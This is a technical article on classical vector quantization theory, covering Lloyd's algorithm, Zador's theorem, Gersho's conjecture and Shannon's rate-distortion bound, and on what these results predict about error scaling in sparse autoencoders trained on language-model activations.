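# What classical vector quantization theory predicts about dictionary learning on neural activations

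## Codebooks, sparse dictionaries and the activations they approximate

Vector quantization is a lossy compression method. It replaces each data vector with the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook, so that a sender needs to transmit only that entry's index. Engineers have used it for speech and images, and the mathematical theory of its error dates to the mid-twentieth century.

Sparse dictionary learning, a later relative of vector quantization, also uses a finite list of vectors, called atoms, but approximates each data vector by a weighted sum of a few of them. It has become a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The lists can be very long. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fitted 16 million atoms to activation vectors from the language model GPT-4.

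A codebook is a special case of a dictionary. Theorems about codebooks therefore suggest predictions about dictionaries that experiments on neural networks can test.

### Activations as sums of directions

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of m numbers, called its activation, which we can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one activation per token at every layer. Gao and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer in turn adds its output. In GPT-2 small, one of the models they studied, m is 768.

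A single coordinate of an activation often responds to several unrelated properties of the input, which makes it hard to interpret. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the value of a feature such as "is written in French" and wᵢ is its direction. If features outnumber dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a reading of one feature picks up some of the others. The features can still be recovered when few are present at once. In one of the paper's examples, three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other. If one feature is active with a positive value, a simple nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions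 cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the idea using small artificial networks, treats such detailed geometry as "much more uncertain" in real models than superposition itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis. If it is right, an activation can usefully be described as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger set.

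### Codebooks and Lloyd's algorithm

A vector quantizer consists of N codewords c₁, …, c_N and a division of the m-dimensional space into N cells. It replaces every point x in cell i with the codeword cᵢ. Its distortion is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − cᵢ‖² over the data. Distortion divided by the variance of the data equals 1 for a quantizer whose only codeword is the mean. The rate is the number of bits needed to send the index of one input's codeword, which is log₂ N if all indices have the same length.

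Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, derived two conditions that the best quantizer must satisfy. He first presented the work in 1957 and was concerned with voltages, so his cells were intervals on a line, but the same reasoning applies in m dimensions:

- If the cells are fixed, each codeword should be the centroid (the mean) of the data in its cell. The mean squared distance from a set of points to one representative is smallest there.
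- If the codewords are fixed, each point should go to its nearest codeword. The resulting regions are known as Voronoi cells.

Lloyd's algorithm applies the two conditions in turn:

1. Choose N starting codewords.
2. Assign each data point to the nearest codeword.
3. Move each codeword to the mean of its points, then return to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the error. On a finite set of T training samples this procedure is the usual way to run k-means clustering, which Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, describe as a form of vector quantization. (The "k" in that name is the number of codewords, here N. The letter k on its own will mean the number of active atoms.)

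A small example shows both the method and its main weakness. The data are the four points (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and N = 2. If the codewords start at (3, 0) and (0, 3), step 2 groups the points by axis and step 3 moves the codewords to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Every point is then at distance 1 from its codeword, so the mean squared error is 1. The variance of the data is 3, so the normalized distortion is one third. No other division into two groups gives a lower error.

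If the algorithm instead starts from (1, 0) and (0, 3), the point (0, 1) is closer to (1, 0), so three points form one group with mean (4/3, 1/3), and (0, 3) remains alone. No point changes groups after that, so the algorithm stops with a mean squared error of 4/3, a third higher than the optimum. Lloyd recognised that his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the best quantizer. Randomized starting rules such as k-means++ bound the expected error relative to the optimum, but they do not ensure that any one run finds it.

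### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is a list of N atoms a₁, …, a_N, usually vectors of length 1. A sparse code for x is a list z of N coefficients, at most k of them nonzero, and the approximation is the sum of the zᵢaᵢ. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix A, the learning problem is to choose A and one code per training sample so as to minimize

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Azₜ‖², with at most k nonzero entries in each zₜ.

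Learning a sparse dictionary is much harder than training a codebook. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, note that finding the sparsest representation exactly is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, so people use approximate "pursuit" methods. Matching pursuit, for instance, adds atoms one at a time, choosing each by its inner product with the part of the signal not yet explained. The K-SVD algorithm alternates between finding the codes by pursuit and updating each atom and its coefficients in turn. In one experiment, Aharon and colleagues learned 441 atoms from patches of face images, with m = 64 and up to ten atoms per patch.

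Running an iterative search for every input is expensive, a problem that *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) already discusses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the search. It is a neural network with one hidden layer, and it computes the code in a single pass:

encoder: z = σ(Wx + b)

decoder: x̂ = Az + b′

Here W and b are learned encoder weights and biases, the function σ sets most entries to zero, the columns of A are the atoms, and b′ is an offset. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z), where S penalizes codes that are not sparse and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions add terms to keep atoms in use.

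Three variants recur in the literature:

- The ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and usually penalizes the sum of the coefficients, the L1 norm.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- The JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each atom, sets entries below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

The choice of sparsity penalty affects reconstruction error as well as sparsity. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that an L1 penalty harms reconstruction because it penalizes the size of coefficients as well as their number. The effect is easy to calculate for the four points above. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the decoder has no offset, and λ = 1. For a point at distance r along an axis, the best coefficient minimizes (r − z)² + z, which gives z = r − ½. Every point then has a squared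 error of ¼, even though each lies exactly in the direction of an atom. The paper's JumpReLU SAE penalizes the number of active atoms instead, which removes this source of error.

### From one codeword to several atoms

If each code z has a single nonzero entry, fixed at 1, and the atoms can have any length, then Az is one column of A, and minimizing the squared error is the k-means problem. Aharon and colleagues call this an extreme case of sparse coding, and K-SVD under these restrictions reproduces k-means exactly. Schnass (2014) starts from the same observation in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* and relaxes the restrictions one by one.

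The first restriction to drop is the fixed coefficient. An atom with a free non-negative coefficient covers a ray from the origin, while a codeword covers only a point. If the coefficient can also be negative, the atom covers a line. This is gain-shape vector quantization, in which the atom gives the shape and the coefficient gives the gain. Schnass shows that the best atom for a group of inputs in the training step is then their leading singular vector, the direction that captures the largest share of their squared length, rather than their mean.

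Two atoms along the axes, with coefficients 1 and 3, reproduce the four points with zero error, while two codewords give an error of 1. But the atoms use two bits per point, one for the axis and one for the coefficient, and the two codewords use only one. With two bits per point, we could use four codewords, one on each point, and also have zero error. The atoms therefore have no advantage on this data set at equal rate.

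The free coefficient can be even less useful on real activations, which Gao and colleagues scale to length 1 before training. If an input of length 1 is at an angle θ to its atom, and we ignore the offsets, a fixed coefficient of 1 gives a squared error of 2 − 2cos θ, and the best free coefficient gives sin² θ. At 30° these errors are 0.268 and 0.25, and for small angles both are close to θ². A one-atom SAE on normalized data should therefore behave much like a codebook on a sphere.

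Allowing k atoms at once makes a larger difference. Any k independent atoms cover a k-dimensional cone if their coefficients are non-negative, and a k-dimensional subspace if the coefficients can take either sign. If the example had a fifth point at (2, 2), one axis atom could get no closer to it than (2, 0) or (0, 2), which leaves a squared error of 4. Both atoms together reproduce that point exactly, along with every other point in its quadrant. But k equals m here, and reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches m.

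The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and a dictionary of 100 atoms already has 161,700 sets of three. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) prove that the TopK encoder divides the input space into cells, one for each set of k atoms, although some cells may be empty. The cells form a power diagram, a generalization of Voronoi cells in which each centre also has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its cell. Within a cell, the SAE's output is an affine function of the input (a linear map plus a constant), whereas a codebook's output is constant.

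Budd and colleagues also identify the most accurate autoencoder of this piecewise affine kind. It gives each cell its own mean and principal axes, the directions in which the data in that cell vary most. In a small test on 100 points in the plane from three clusters, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one principal axis per cluster. An SAE is less accurate than the optimal autoencoder because its cells share atoms. This sharing is also the reason to use an SAE for interpretation, since each coefficient refers to the same direction for every input.

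### Where classical results could fail

Codebooks and SAEs differ in four ways, each of which might keep a result about codebooks from applying to SAEs.

- Coefficients are real numbers. A codebook has N possible outputs, while even a one-atom code with a free coefficient has infinitely many. Its rate is not defined until someone decides how finely to round the coefficients.
- Atoms add up. In k-means each codeword depends only on the points in its own cell, so one can update the codewords separately. With several atoms per input, Aharon and colleagues note, the updates become coupled. Part of the centroid condition survives: if the codes are fixed, finding the best decoder is still an ordinary least-squares problem.
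- The encoder is learned and makes one pass. A codebook finds the nearest codeword by definition. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the form of an SAE's encoder limits which codes it can produce. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, for example, each atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. The encoder may therefore miss the best code that its own dictionary allows, and the measured error includes this loss as well as the limits of the dictionary.
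- Sparsity takes the place of a bit budget. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the number of active atoms as the communication cost, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the code. Neither charges for the size of the dictionary. In bits, doubling a codebook costs one extra bit per input. Doubling a large dictionary costs about k extra bits, because each of the k active atoms comes from a list twice as long.

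One practical question is how fast the error falls as N grows with k fixed. For codebooks, Zador's theorem gives the rate, which depends on the dimension of the data.

The second is how much of the dictionary is unused. Lloyd showed that an optimal quantizer has no empty cells, because moving an unused codeword to a cell with data would reduce the error. But Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the atoms in trained SAEs were dead, meaning they had stopped activating.

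The third question is how large N should be for a given amount of training data. Reconstruction error alone is not enough to determine this. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with atoms placed densely throughout the space, but the dictionary would not show anything about the structure of the data.

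## How the error of a codebook falls as it grows

For any data with finite variance, the average squared error of the best codebook tends to zero as the number of codewords grows. Pagès (2007), in *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications*, proves this with a codebook chosen without using the data. List points z₁, z₂, … that come arbitrarily close to every location in the space, such as all points with rational coordinates, and use the first N as codewords. For any input x, the distance to the nearest codeword tends to zero as N grows. The squared distance never exceeds ‖x − z₁‖², which has a finite average because the data have finite variance, so the average squared distance also tends to zero by the dominated convergence theorem. The best codebook of each size has an error no larger than this one's, so its error tends to zero too.

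The best error also falls with every added codeword, until there is one for each distinct data point. Neither fact shows how fast the error falls. The proof works even in infinite-dimensional spaces, where the error can fall very slowly. For paths of Brownian motion, Pagès gives a squared error proportional to 1/log N for a codebook of N codewords, so squaring N only halves it. In finite dimensions, the error follows a power law.

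### Why the error follows a power law

Suppose the data are uniform on a cube of side 1 in d dimensions. Cut the cube into N smaller cubes of side h = N^(−1/d) and put a codeword at the centre of each. Each coordinate of an input then differs from its codeword by an amount uniform between −h/2 and h/2, which has mean square h²/12. Adding up the d coordinates gives

D = (d/12) N^(−2/d).

Halving the width of the cells divides the error by four but takes 2^d times as many codewords.

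No other arrangement of cells can improve on this power of N. Among all cells of a given volume, a ball has the smallest mean squared distance to its centre. The N cells have an average volume of 1/N, so the error is at least d/(d+2) · V_d^(−2/d) · N^(−2/d), where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Balls leave gaps when d is 2 or more, so no codebook reaches this bound. The bound has the same power of N as the error of the cubic grid, so the shape of the cells affects only the constant in front.

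The best possible constant is J_d, the limit of N^(2/d) times the lowest error for uniform data on the cube. We can see why a limit exists by shrinking any codebook for the cube to half size and putting a copy in each of the 2^d half-sized subcubes. The new codebook has 2^d times as many codewords and at most a quarter of the error, so N^(2/d) times the error does not increase. Pagès notes that the limit is also the lowest value of this product over all N. J_d N^(−2/d) is therefore a lower bound on the error for uniform data on the cube at every codebook size, including small ones.

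The power law is a straight line of slope −2/d on a plot of log error against log N. If the error is written as proportional to N^(−s), then s = 2/d for a codebook. When N is the size of a dictionary, s is called the width exponent. Doubling N removes 75% of the error when d = 1, 50% when d = 2 and less than 7% when d = 20.

### Zador's theorem

Paul Zador extended the power law from uniform data to general distributions, beginning with a doctoral thesis in the 1960s. Let D_N be the lowest mean squared error of any codebook with N codewords, and let p be the probability density of the data. Then, as N grows,

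N^(2/d) D_N → J_d · ( ∫ p(x)^(d/(d+2)) dx )^((d+2)/d).

The second factor, the density term, measures how widely the data are spread. For uniform data on a region of volume V, it equals V^(2/d). Scaling any data set by a factor c multiplies the term by c², because the error is a squared distance.

In *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, Boutoille and Pagès (2026) assume that the average of ‖x‖^(2+δ) is finite for some δ > 0, which is slightly stronger than finite variance. This condition limits the error from rare, distant inputs. Without it, the right-hand side is still a lower bound for large N, but the error may fall more slowly. If the distribution looks the same in every direction from the origin, finite variance is enough.

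The density p describes only the part of the distribution that has a density. Any singular part, such as a point mass or data on a curve or surface of zero volume, contributes nothing to the limit. For example, if half the inputs are identical and the other half are uniform on a cube, one codeword represents the identical half exactly, and the limit is half what it would be for the uniform data alone. If the whole distribution is singular, the limit is zero, and the theorem shows only that the error falls faster than N^(−2/d).

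A complete proof took decades. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, explains that Zador's original argument and a 1982 version by Bucklew and Wise both constructed codebooks by stretching and squeezing a uniform one to suit the density. In two or more dimensions, this method cannot reach the optimum for most densities, including the Gaussian. Graf and Luschgy gave the first complete proof in 2000. They started with uniform data on a cube, then treated mixtures of uniform data on several cubes, and finally approximated a general density by such mixtures, using Pierce's lemma to bound the approximation error.

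### Where an optimal codebook puts its codewords

The density term comes from a choice about where to spend codewords. The argument uses the high-resolution regime, in which the codebook is so large that p is nearly constant within each cell. Let λ(x) be the fraction of codewords per unit volume near x, so that λ integrates to 1. A cell near x has volume 1/(Nλ), and the mean squared error there is J_d (Nλ)^(−2/d). Averaging over the data gives

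D ≈ J_d N^(−2/d) ∫ p(x) λ(x)^(−2/d) dx.

At the optimum, moving a few codewords from one region to another must make no difference to first order. This requires p λ^(−(d+2)/d) to have the same value everywhere, and therefore

λ(x) ∝ p(x)^(d/(d+2)).

Substituting this λ into the integral gives Zador's formula.

The probability that an input falls in a given cell is p/(Nλ), which is proportional to p^(2/(d+2)). Multiplying this probability by the local error gives the cell's share of the total error, which is proportional to the constant quantity p λ^(−(d+2)/d). Every cell therefore contributes the same distortion, D/N. Cells in sparse regions receive fewer inputs, but they are larger, and the higher error per input offsets the lower probability.

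An optimal codebook spreads inputs more evenly across its codewords as the dimension d grows. If one region has eight times the data density of another, then for d = 1 it gets twice as many codewords per unit length, and each of its cells receives four times as many inputs. For d = 20, it gets 6.6 times as many codewords per unit volume, and each cell receives only 1.2 times as many inputs. At that dimension, even a millionfold difference in density leads to only a 3.5-fold difference in inputs per cell, so an optimal codebook in high dimensions has almost no rarely used codewords.

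Differentiating Zador's formula with respect to N, the number of codewords, shows that adding one codeword reduces the error D by about (2/d) · D/N, or 2/d of one cell's average share of the total distortion. At d = 20, this is a tenth of a cell's share.

Graf and Luschgy proved that the fraction of codewords in any fixed region approaches the value given by the formula for λ. The claims about single cells are harder to prove. *The local quantization behavior of absolutely continuous probabilities* (Graf, Luschgy and Pagès, 2010) proves them in a weaker form, up to constant factors, for a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Within any bounded region well inside the data, the distortion of every cell lies between two fixed multiples of D/N, and its probability lies between two fixed multiples of the predicted value. For data on a connected, bounded region without infinitely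 thin spikes, and with a density bounded above and away from zero, the paper also shows that cells cannot become long slivers, because the largest ball inside a cell and the smallest ball around it both have a radius of order N^(−1/d).

The exact versions, in which the ratio to the prediction tends to 1 for every cell, remain conjectures. The factor 2/d in the gain from an extra codeword is also a conjecture, although Graf and colleagues prove that the gain is of order N^(−(1+2/d)). Exact equality of the cells' distortions has been proved only for certain families of one-dimensional distributions. Conversely, Kreitmeier shows in *Asymptotic optimality of scalar Gersho quantizers* that, in one dimension, a codebook whose cells all have exactly equal distortion is optimal in the limit of large N.

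### Gersho's conjecture and the value of the constant

In 1979 Allen Gersho conjectured that, for uniform data and large N, the cells of the best codebook are all copies of one shape that tiles space. If so, J_d is the mean squared distance from points in that shape to its centre when the shape has volume 1. The conjecture would also rule out optimal codebooks that mix large and small cells within a region of uniform density, which a theorem about regional averages does not.

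The conjecture holds for d = 1, where the cells are equal intervals, and for d = 2, where László Fejes Tóth proved in 1959 that they are regular hexagons. It remains open for d = 3 and above. The natural candidate in three dimensions is the truncated octahedron, which has six square and eight hexagonal faces and is the cell of the body-centred cubic lattice. Barnes and Sloane proved in 1983 that no other lattice has a lower error. *Local crystallization in three-dimensional quantization* (Aydın and Iacobelli, 2026) shows that small periodic distortions of this lattice increase the error for large N, even when the result is no longer a lattice, but a very different arrangement could still have a lower error.

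A closely related problem, dividing space into cells of equal volume with the least surface area, gives some reason for caution. Kelvin proposed a slightly curved version of the same cells, but in 1994 Weaire and Phelan found a better arrangement that uses two different shapes. Aydın and Iacobelli report that this arrangement does worse than the body-centred cubic lattice when tested for quantization.

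The exact value of J_d is known only for d = 1 and d = 2. For d = 3, Boutoille and Pagès conjecture that it is the value for truncated octahedra, about 0.2356. For d = 4, Liu (2026) proves in *Optimality of the $D_4$ lattice quantizer* that the best lattice is D₄. The best codebooks are hard to identify because the optimization problem is non-convex in two or more dimensions (Bourne, Cagnetti and Roper, 2026, *Optimality of the BCC lattice among 3D lattice quantizers*). Simple bounds still leave little uncertainty about the size of J_d. The ball gives a lower bound in every dimension, and any codebook gives an upper bound.

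In high dimensions, placing codewords at random is nearly optimal. With N random codewords per unit volume, the chance of finding none within distance r of an input is exp(−N V_d r^d), where V_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. Integrating this gives a mean squared error of Γ(1 + 2/d) V_d^(−2/d) N^(−2/d), where Γ is the gamma function. This is Zador's upper bound on the error of the best codebook. The table compares these limits with the cubic grid.

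| d | Lower limit on J_d | Upper limit on J_d | Source of upper limit | Cubic grid (d/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | equal intervals (exact) | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.1604 | 0.1604 | hexagons (exact) | 0.1667 |
| 3 | 0.2309 | 0.2356 | truncated octahedra | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 0.3001 | 0.3064 | D₄ lattice | 0.3333 |
| 20 | 1.310 | 1.371 | random codewords | 1.667 |

The remaining uncertainty in J_d is about 2% for d = 3 and 4, and about 5% for d = 20. As d grows, the two limits converge and J_d approaches d/(2πe), or about d/17.1. At d = 20 this approximation gives 1.17, which is more than 10% too low.

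The table also shows that better cell shapes reduce the error only a little. The cubic grid's error is at most 1.42 times the optimum in any dimension, a gap of 1.53 decibels. According to *HyperQuant* (2026), which uses lattices to compress large neural networks, the eight-dimensional lattice E₈ recovers 0.65 decibels of this, which makes its error 14% lower than the cubic grid's. Careful placement of codewords matters more in low dimensions. On a line, random codewords give six times the error of evenly spaced ones, but at d = 20 their error is within 5% of the best possible. Gersho's conjecture is a minor uncertainty in predicting how error changes with N, because it affects neither the exponent nor the density term.

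### Data on a curved surface

Network activations have m coordinates, but they may lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with a smaller intrinsic dimension d. Zador's theorem in m dimensions gives no useful rate for a distribution on such a surface, because the surface has zero volume and the distribution is therefore singular. The same reasoning works if we measure area within the surface instead of volume. A small patch of the surface is nearly flat, so covering it with codewords is a d-dimensional problem, and N codewords give cells about N^(−1/d) wide. The squared error therefore falls as N^(−2/d), regardless of m.

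Gruber and Kloeckner proved this version of the theorem for data confined to a bounded part of a manifold, and Iacobelli extended it to unbounded data. The formula is the same as before, with d-dimensional area in place of volume. *Optimal Riemannian quantization with an application to air traffic analysis* (Le Brigant and Puechmorel, 2018) restates Iacobelli's theorem and the density of codewords, which is again proportional to p^(d/(d+2)).

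Unbounded manifolds need an extra condition, because a negatively curved surface has much more area far from the centre than a flat one. *Asymptotic quantization of measures on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (Aydin and Iacobelli, 2024) describes a distribution on the hyperbolic plane for which the average of every power of the distance from the centre is finite but N^(2/d) D_N still goes to infinity. The paper replaces Iacobelli's condition with a weaker one based on how many small balls it takes to cover a large sphere.

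These theorems measure distance along the surface and keep the codewords on it, whereas k-means uses straight-line distance and its codewords are means, which usually lie slightly off a curved surface. Aydin's 2025 theorem covers this case for rectifiable distributions, which include data on a smooth surface or on a countable collection of them, possibly with corners and edges. The codewords can be anywhere in the surrounding space, and the limit has the same constant J_d and the same density term. The theorem requires a condition on the tails and thin parts of the distribution, which Aydin shows holds for compact sets of finite Minkowski content, roughly those whose thickened versions shrink in volume at the rate expected for dimension d. Some bounded but irregular sets violate the condition, and for these the limit can be infinite.

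The unit circle, with data spread evenly around it, is a simple test. Here d = 1, J₁ = 1/12 and the density term is (2π)², so the theorem predicts an error of π²/(3N²), or about 3.29/N². This gives 0.051 for N = 8 and 0.0057 for N = 24. The data have a variance of 1, so these are also the normalized distortions. The exact error of N equal arcs, with a codeword at the mean of each, is 1 − (sin α/α)², where α = π/N. For N = 8 this is 0.0504, and keeping the codewords on the circle raises it to 0.0510. The values would be the same if the circle lay in a 768-dimensional space. (Short straight segments in place of points would give a faster rate.)

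*Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports this exponent in diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. A model that perfectly fits its n training points can generate only those points, so the mean squared distance from the true surface to the nearest possible output is the error of a codebook with n codewords. On a two-dimensional sphere, a log–log plot of this error against n had a slope of −1, as the theory predicts for d = 2. In a second model, which had the sphere's rotational symmetry about one axis built in, each training point stood for a circle of outputs. That left only one coordinate to cover, and the slope was −2. The training points were not an optimal codebook, but a theorem in the paper shows that using random points changes only the constant, not the exponent.

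Practical algorithms can also benefit from a low intrinsic dimension without being given the surface's location. *Random projection trees for vector quantization* (2008) reports that when a method repeatedly splits the data along random directions, each level of splitting removes about a 1/d fraction of the error, regardless of m. The guaranteed rate is N^(−1/O(d)), so the exponent is of order 1/d but may be smaller than the optimal 2/d.

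Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface. Suppose we add a little noise to the circle in every direction perpendicular to it, with a total variance of 0.01. The distribution now has a density in m dimensions, so Zador's theorem gives an exponent of 2/m for large N. But for moderate N, the codewords lie near the circle and the error is about 3.29/N² + 0.01. The first term falls below the second at N = 19. After that the curve is almost flat, because reducing the noise term would take a number of codewords exponential in m. A measured curve can therefore show the exponent set by the surface's dimension at first and then level off.

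If some of the data lie on a curve and the rest on a two-dimensional sheet, the lowest achievable error falls as N^(−2) on the curve and as N^(−1) on the sheet. For large N, the error on the whole dataset therefore falls as N^(−1), even if the sheet holds only a small part of the data.

### Gaussian data and Shannon's bound

The same power law also follows from information theory. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits per input that can achieve a given distortion. For white Gaussian data, whose d coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the lowest normalized distortion at R bits per dimension is 2^(−2R), so each additional bit per dimension divides the error by four. A codebook with N codewords uses log₂ N bits per input, so R = (log₂ N)/d, and 2^(−2R) equals N^(−2/d).

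Shannon's limit describes coding many inputs together in long blocks, so for a codebook that codes one input at a time, N^(−2/d) is a lower bound on the normalized distortion at every N and d. Zador's theorem gives the best codebook's distance above this bound for large N. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in each coordinate, the density term is 2π((d+2)/d)^((d+2)/2), which approaches 2πe as d grows. Since J_d approaches d/(2πe), the product of J_d and the density term approaches d, the total variance, and the normalized distortion approaches N^(−2/d). For large N, the best codebook's error is 2.72 times Shannon's bound at d = 1 and between 1.17 and 1.23 times the bound at d = 20.

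With d = 20 and a million codewords, Shannon's bound is 10^(−0.6), so at least 25% of the variance remains. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) gives an upper bound by placing N random codewords on a sphere of radius r around the mean. It shows that, with the best r, the expected error is the total variance minus r². For the same d and N, this formula gives about 30% of the variance. The best codebook of this size therefore leaves between 25% and about 30% of the variance.

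For white Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, Shannon's bound shows that reducing the error to 10% of the variance takes at least 10^10 codewords, and Zador's formula gives 5 to 8 × 10^10. If such data filled all 768 dimensions of an activation in GPT-2 small, a million codewords could reduce the error by at most 3.5% of the variance.

For other kinds of data, the Rényi information dimension replaces d. It measures how quickly the number of bits needed to describe a point grows as its coordinates are rounded more finely, and it equals d for data with a density on a d-dimensional manifold. This dimension has a known link to the rate-distortion curve at small distortions, which *Pairwise distortion distribution for compression and quantization* (2026) uses to derive bounds from the distances between pairs of data points.

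### How large N must be

Zador's theorem describes the limit of large N, and Pronzato and Zhigljavsky point out that it is informative only when N^(1/d), roughly the number of codewords along each axis, is large. The derivation assumes that the density hardly changes within a cell, which is false for Gaussian data with only two codewords per axis.

On the circle, the regime begins with only a few codewords. The formula 3.29/N² is 9% too high for N = 4 and 2% too high for N = 8. In higher dimensions, the same number of codewords per axis requires a much larger codebook. For d = 20, a million codewords provide only about two per axis, and ten per axis would take 10^20. A codebook as large as Gao and colleagues' 16-million-atom dictionary has at least ten codewords per axis only if d is 7 or less.

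Pagès gives an upper bound on the error of order N^(−2/d) that holds for every N, including outside the high-resolution regime, although its constant depends on d and on the tails of the data. When N is small, the measured slope can give the wrong dimension. On the circle, the error falls with an exponent of 1.65 between N = 2 and N = 4, and setting this equal to 2/d gives a dimension of 1.2 instead of 1. Between N = 8 and N = 24 the exponent is 1.98, close to the expected 2. In very high dimensions the early part of the curve is almost flat. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that if N grows more slowly than exponentially in d, the best radius for their sphere of codewords shrinks towards zero, so the codewords gather near the mean and remove almost none of the variance.

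The error depends more on how unevenly the variance is spread across directions than on the number of dimensions. Brownian motion has infinitely many dimensions, but the variance in its i-th principal direction falls roughly as 1/i². By Pagès's formula, the error with a million codewords is only about 3% of the total variance, far less than for white Gaussian data in 20 dimensions. The best codebook ignores directions whose variance is too small to justify using bits on them. Pagès shows that its codewords span only a finite number of principal directions, and that this number grows at least as fast as log N, where N is the number of codewords.

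If the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−b), with b > 1, the squared error of quantizing a Gaussian process is proportional to (log N)^(−(b−1)), which is not a power law in N. The slope on a log–log plot at codebook size N is then −(b−1)/ln N. For b = 2, a fit near N = 1,000 would suggest an intrinsic dimension of about 14, and a fit near N = 1,000,000 would suggest about 28. The curve can look straight over one or two powers of ten in N, so a good power-law fit does not establish that the data have a fixed intrinsic dimension.

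## What changes when codewords are added together

With a codebook of N = 16,384 codewords, the code for one input takes 14 bits, because 2^14 = 16,384. A sparse code that uses 32 atoms from a list of the same length can choose them in C(N, 32) ways, where C is the binomial coefficient. This is about 3 × 10^99 choices, and identifying one of them takes log₂ C(N, 32), or about 330 bits. Sending 32 separate indices would take 448 bits, but the order of the atoms does not matter, which saves 118 bits.

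The 330 bits cover only the choice of atoms. The coefficients cost extra, and at 8 bits each they would add 256 bits.

Doubling N adds only 32 bits to the sparse code, while doubling k from 32 to 64 adds about 270 bits.

Nobody could store a codebook with 10^99 entries. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the activation width of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, contains only about 38 million numbers. But the dictionary's outputs share atoms, so they can't be chosen as freely as the codewords in a codebook, and we can't tell from the bit count alone how much the error falls.

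### The least possible error on white Gaussian data

Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, derived a limit on this error while studying noise removal. Sparse approximation can clean a noisy signal only if the dictionary represents the signal well and the noise badly, so they asked how well any dictionary can represent pure noise. Suppose the data are white Gaussian in m dimensions, and the best approximation to each input uses k of the N atoms. The normalized distortion is then at least

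(1 − k/m) · (k/m)^(k/(m−k)) · C(N, k)^(−2/(m−k)).

The first factor is the error with k fixed atoms, which span a k-dimensional subspace and capture a fraction k/m of the variance. The other two factors limit how much the error can fall when the subspace is chosen separately for each input from C(N, k) possibilities.

The theorem holds for every dictionary and for finite N, m and k, with k smaller than both m and N. It allows any real coefficients, with unlimited precision. An SAE with at most k active atoms cannot beat the bound because it has fewer options. Its coefficients are usually non-negative, and its encoder may miss the best code. The decoder's offset does not help, because subtracting it only shifts the mean of the data, and the theorem allows any mean.

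The proof imagines a sender who has to transmit the input x in bits:

1. The sender finds the best sparse approximation x̂ and transmits which k atoms it uses. This takes at most log₂ C(N, k) bits.
2. The sender rounds x̂ to a nearby point in the span of those atoms, using b more bits.
3. The rounding error lies within that span, and x − x̂ is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the total squared error is the sparse approximation error plus the rounding error.
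4. Shannon's rate-distortion function sets a minimum for the total error at this number of bits. Rate-distortion theory also guarantees that b bits are enough to keep the rounding error below a certain level. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives a lower bound on the sparse approximation error.

The bound holds for every b, so Fletcher and colleagues choose the value that makes the difference in step 4 largest. With m = 2,304, k = 32 and N = 16,384, that value is about 105 bits, or 3.3 bits per coefficient. The sender then uses 435 bits in total, for which Shannon's limit is an error of 77.0% of the variance. The rounding error is at most 1.1%, so the sparse approximation must leave at least 75.9% of the variance unexplained.

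The table compares this result with simpler codes for the same data. The row for one codeword uses Shannon's bound, and the row for fixed atoms gives an exact value.

| Code (m = 2,304, N = 16,384) | Bits to identify the atoms | Bits added by doubling N | Least variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codeword | 14 | 1 | 99.2% |
| One atom with a free coefficient | 14 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 32 fixed atoms | 0 | 0 | 98.6% |
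| 32 atoms chosen for each input | 330 | 32 | 75.9% |
| 64 atoms chosen for each input | 600 | 64 | 60.5% |

Most of the possible improvement comes from choosing atoms separately for each input. The 32 coefficients alone remove only 1.4% of the variance.

When N is much larger than k, doubling N multiplies C(N, k) by about 2^k. The bound is therefore proportional to N^(−2k/(m−k)), a power law with width exponent

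s = 2k/(m−k).

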